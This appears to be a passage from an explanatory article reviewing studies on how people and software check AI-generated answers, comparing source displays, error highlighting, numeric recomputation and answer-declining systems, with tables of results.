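*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of helping people check answers against a source. The 162 participants judged facts that an AI model had extracted from articles about endangered animals. Some could open the full article, some saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and some saw an AI-written text explaining why the answer was right. The model had made no errors, so the researchers had it write plausible wrong answers, which made up 30% of the total.

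| What people saw | Seconds per answer | Judged correctly | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 86% | 74% | 9% | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 83% | 81% | 16% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| AI explanation | 25 | 81% | 41% | 2% | 1.8 | 1.2 |

The last four columns are approximate because they are calculated from the paper's average accuracy and acceptance rates. The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance. But per 100 answers, people accepted about 8 wrong ones with the full article, 6 with the paragraphs and 18 with the explanation. People who read the explanations could tell right answers from wrong ones almost as well as the others, but they accepted far more answers. An evaluation that reported only accuracy would have missed this difference in acceptance.

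The explanations may be an unusually bad case, since the researchers instructed the model to justify each answer. People also rejected more correct answers when they were given paragraphs, perhaps because the paragraphs sometimes left out the evidence. The full text seemed to work best for lists and summaries, which draw on several parts of an article. At these speeds, checking a report with 200 claims would take about two and a half hours with full articles and under two hours with paragraphs.

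Highlighting suspicious sentences can also help. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) had 12 people answer quiz questions about fictional company documents, using AI answers with planted errors. Participants could open the documents but had five minutes per task.

| Display | Quiz answers correct |
|---|---|
| No highlighting | 78% |
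| One colour for all suspicious sentences | 84% |
| Separate colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 88% |
| Separate colours and an explanation | 87% |

Using two colours instead of one added about 11% to the time per completed task, without a clear gain in accuracy. The explanations didn't improve accuracy either, but participants ranked the display with explanations as the most useful. There is weak evidence that they opened the documents less often when they had explanations.

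The highlights came from a nearly perfect detector, and real detectors are less accurate. GPT-5, which had also written the texts, flagged all 104 sentences with errors and only 19 of the 501 sound ones. When the researchers deliberately reversed the labels for some tasks, accuracy on those tasks was 79%, compared with 90% on tasks with correct labels. The tasks weren't matched for difficulty, so this difference is only weak evidence of how a bad detector would affect accuracy.

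### Checking numbers by machine

Software can check figures much faster than people can, but the result depends on what it compares. *Number matching* searches the source for every figure in the answer. *Recomputation* repeats the calculation, using either the answer's own figures or figures retrieved again from the source. The table shows these checks applied to the retailer whose operating margin was 10.0% in 2025, and to a filing that the auditors later corrected.

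| Error | Number matching | Recomputing from the answer's figures | Recomputing from the filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures from 2024 (8.0%) | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Net income used as operating income (7.0%) | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Thousands instead of millions (10.0%) | Missed if the software ignores units | Missed | Missed, because the margin is the same |
| Invented subtotal (11.0%) | Caught | Missed | Caught |
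| Correct copy of a wrong filing | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Recomputing from an answer's own figures is a plausibility check, because it tests only whether the figures agree with each other. It takes little effort and is useful for catching bad arithmetic. Some psychology journals have tried software that recalculates p-values from the statistics printed beside them, but it can't show whether a researcher or a model made those statistics up. A clearer layout can help people follow the steps in a model's reasoning. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people located the faulty step 85% of the time with an interactive diagram and 66% with ordinary text.

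Recomputing from the filing catches the most errors, but somebody has to specify the right company, year and line item for every figure. Leaving that to a language model is risky. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025) tested an AI checker on data from ten documents, with errors deliberately added to the data. The checker caught one of ten wrong publication dates and none of the 40 wrong cells created by swapping columns or rows. It even cited page numbers to confirm the swapped entries, which did appear in the documents but didn't answer the questions they had been matched to.

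### Declining to answer

A system can also check an answer before the reader sees it. In *Generate but Verify*, Filice, Haramaty and colleagues (2025) have systems predict whether each answer is faithful to the retrieved passages while generating it. If a system predicts that an answer is unfaithful, it can search again or decline to answer. This takes none of the reader's time, but it loses some correct answers. It also doesn't catch an answer that is faithful to a clear but outdated passage.

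That last weakness applies to every check that uses a single source. To find the error, someone needs a second source that doesn't depend on the first, such as the auditors' correction.
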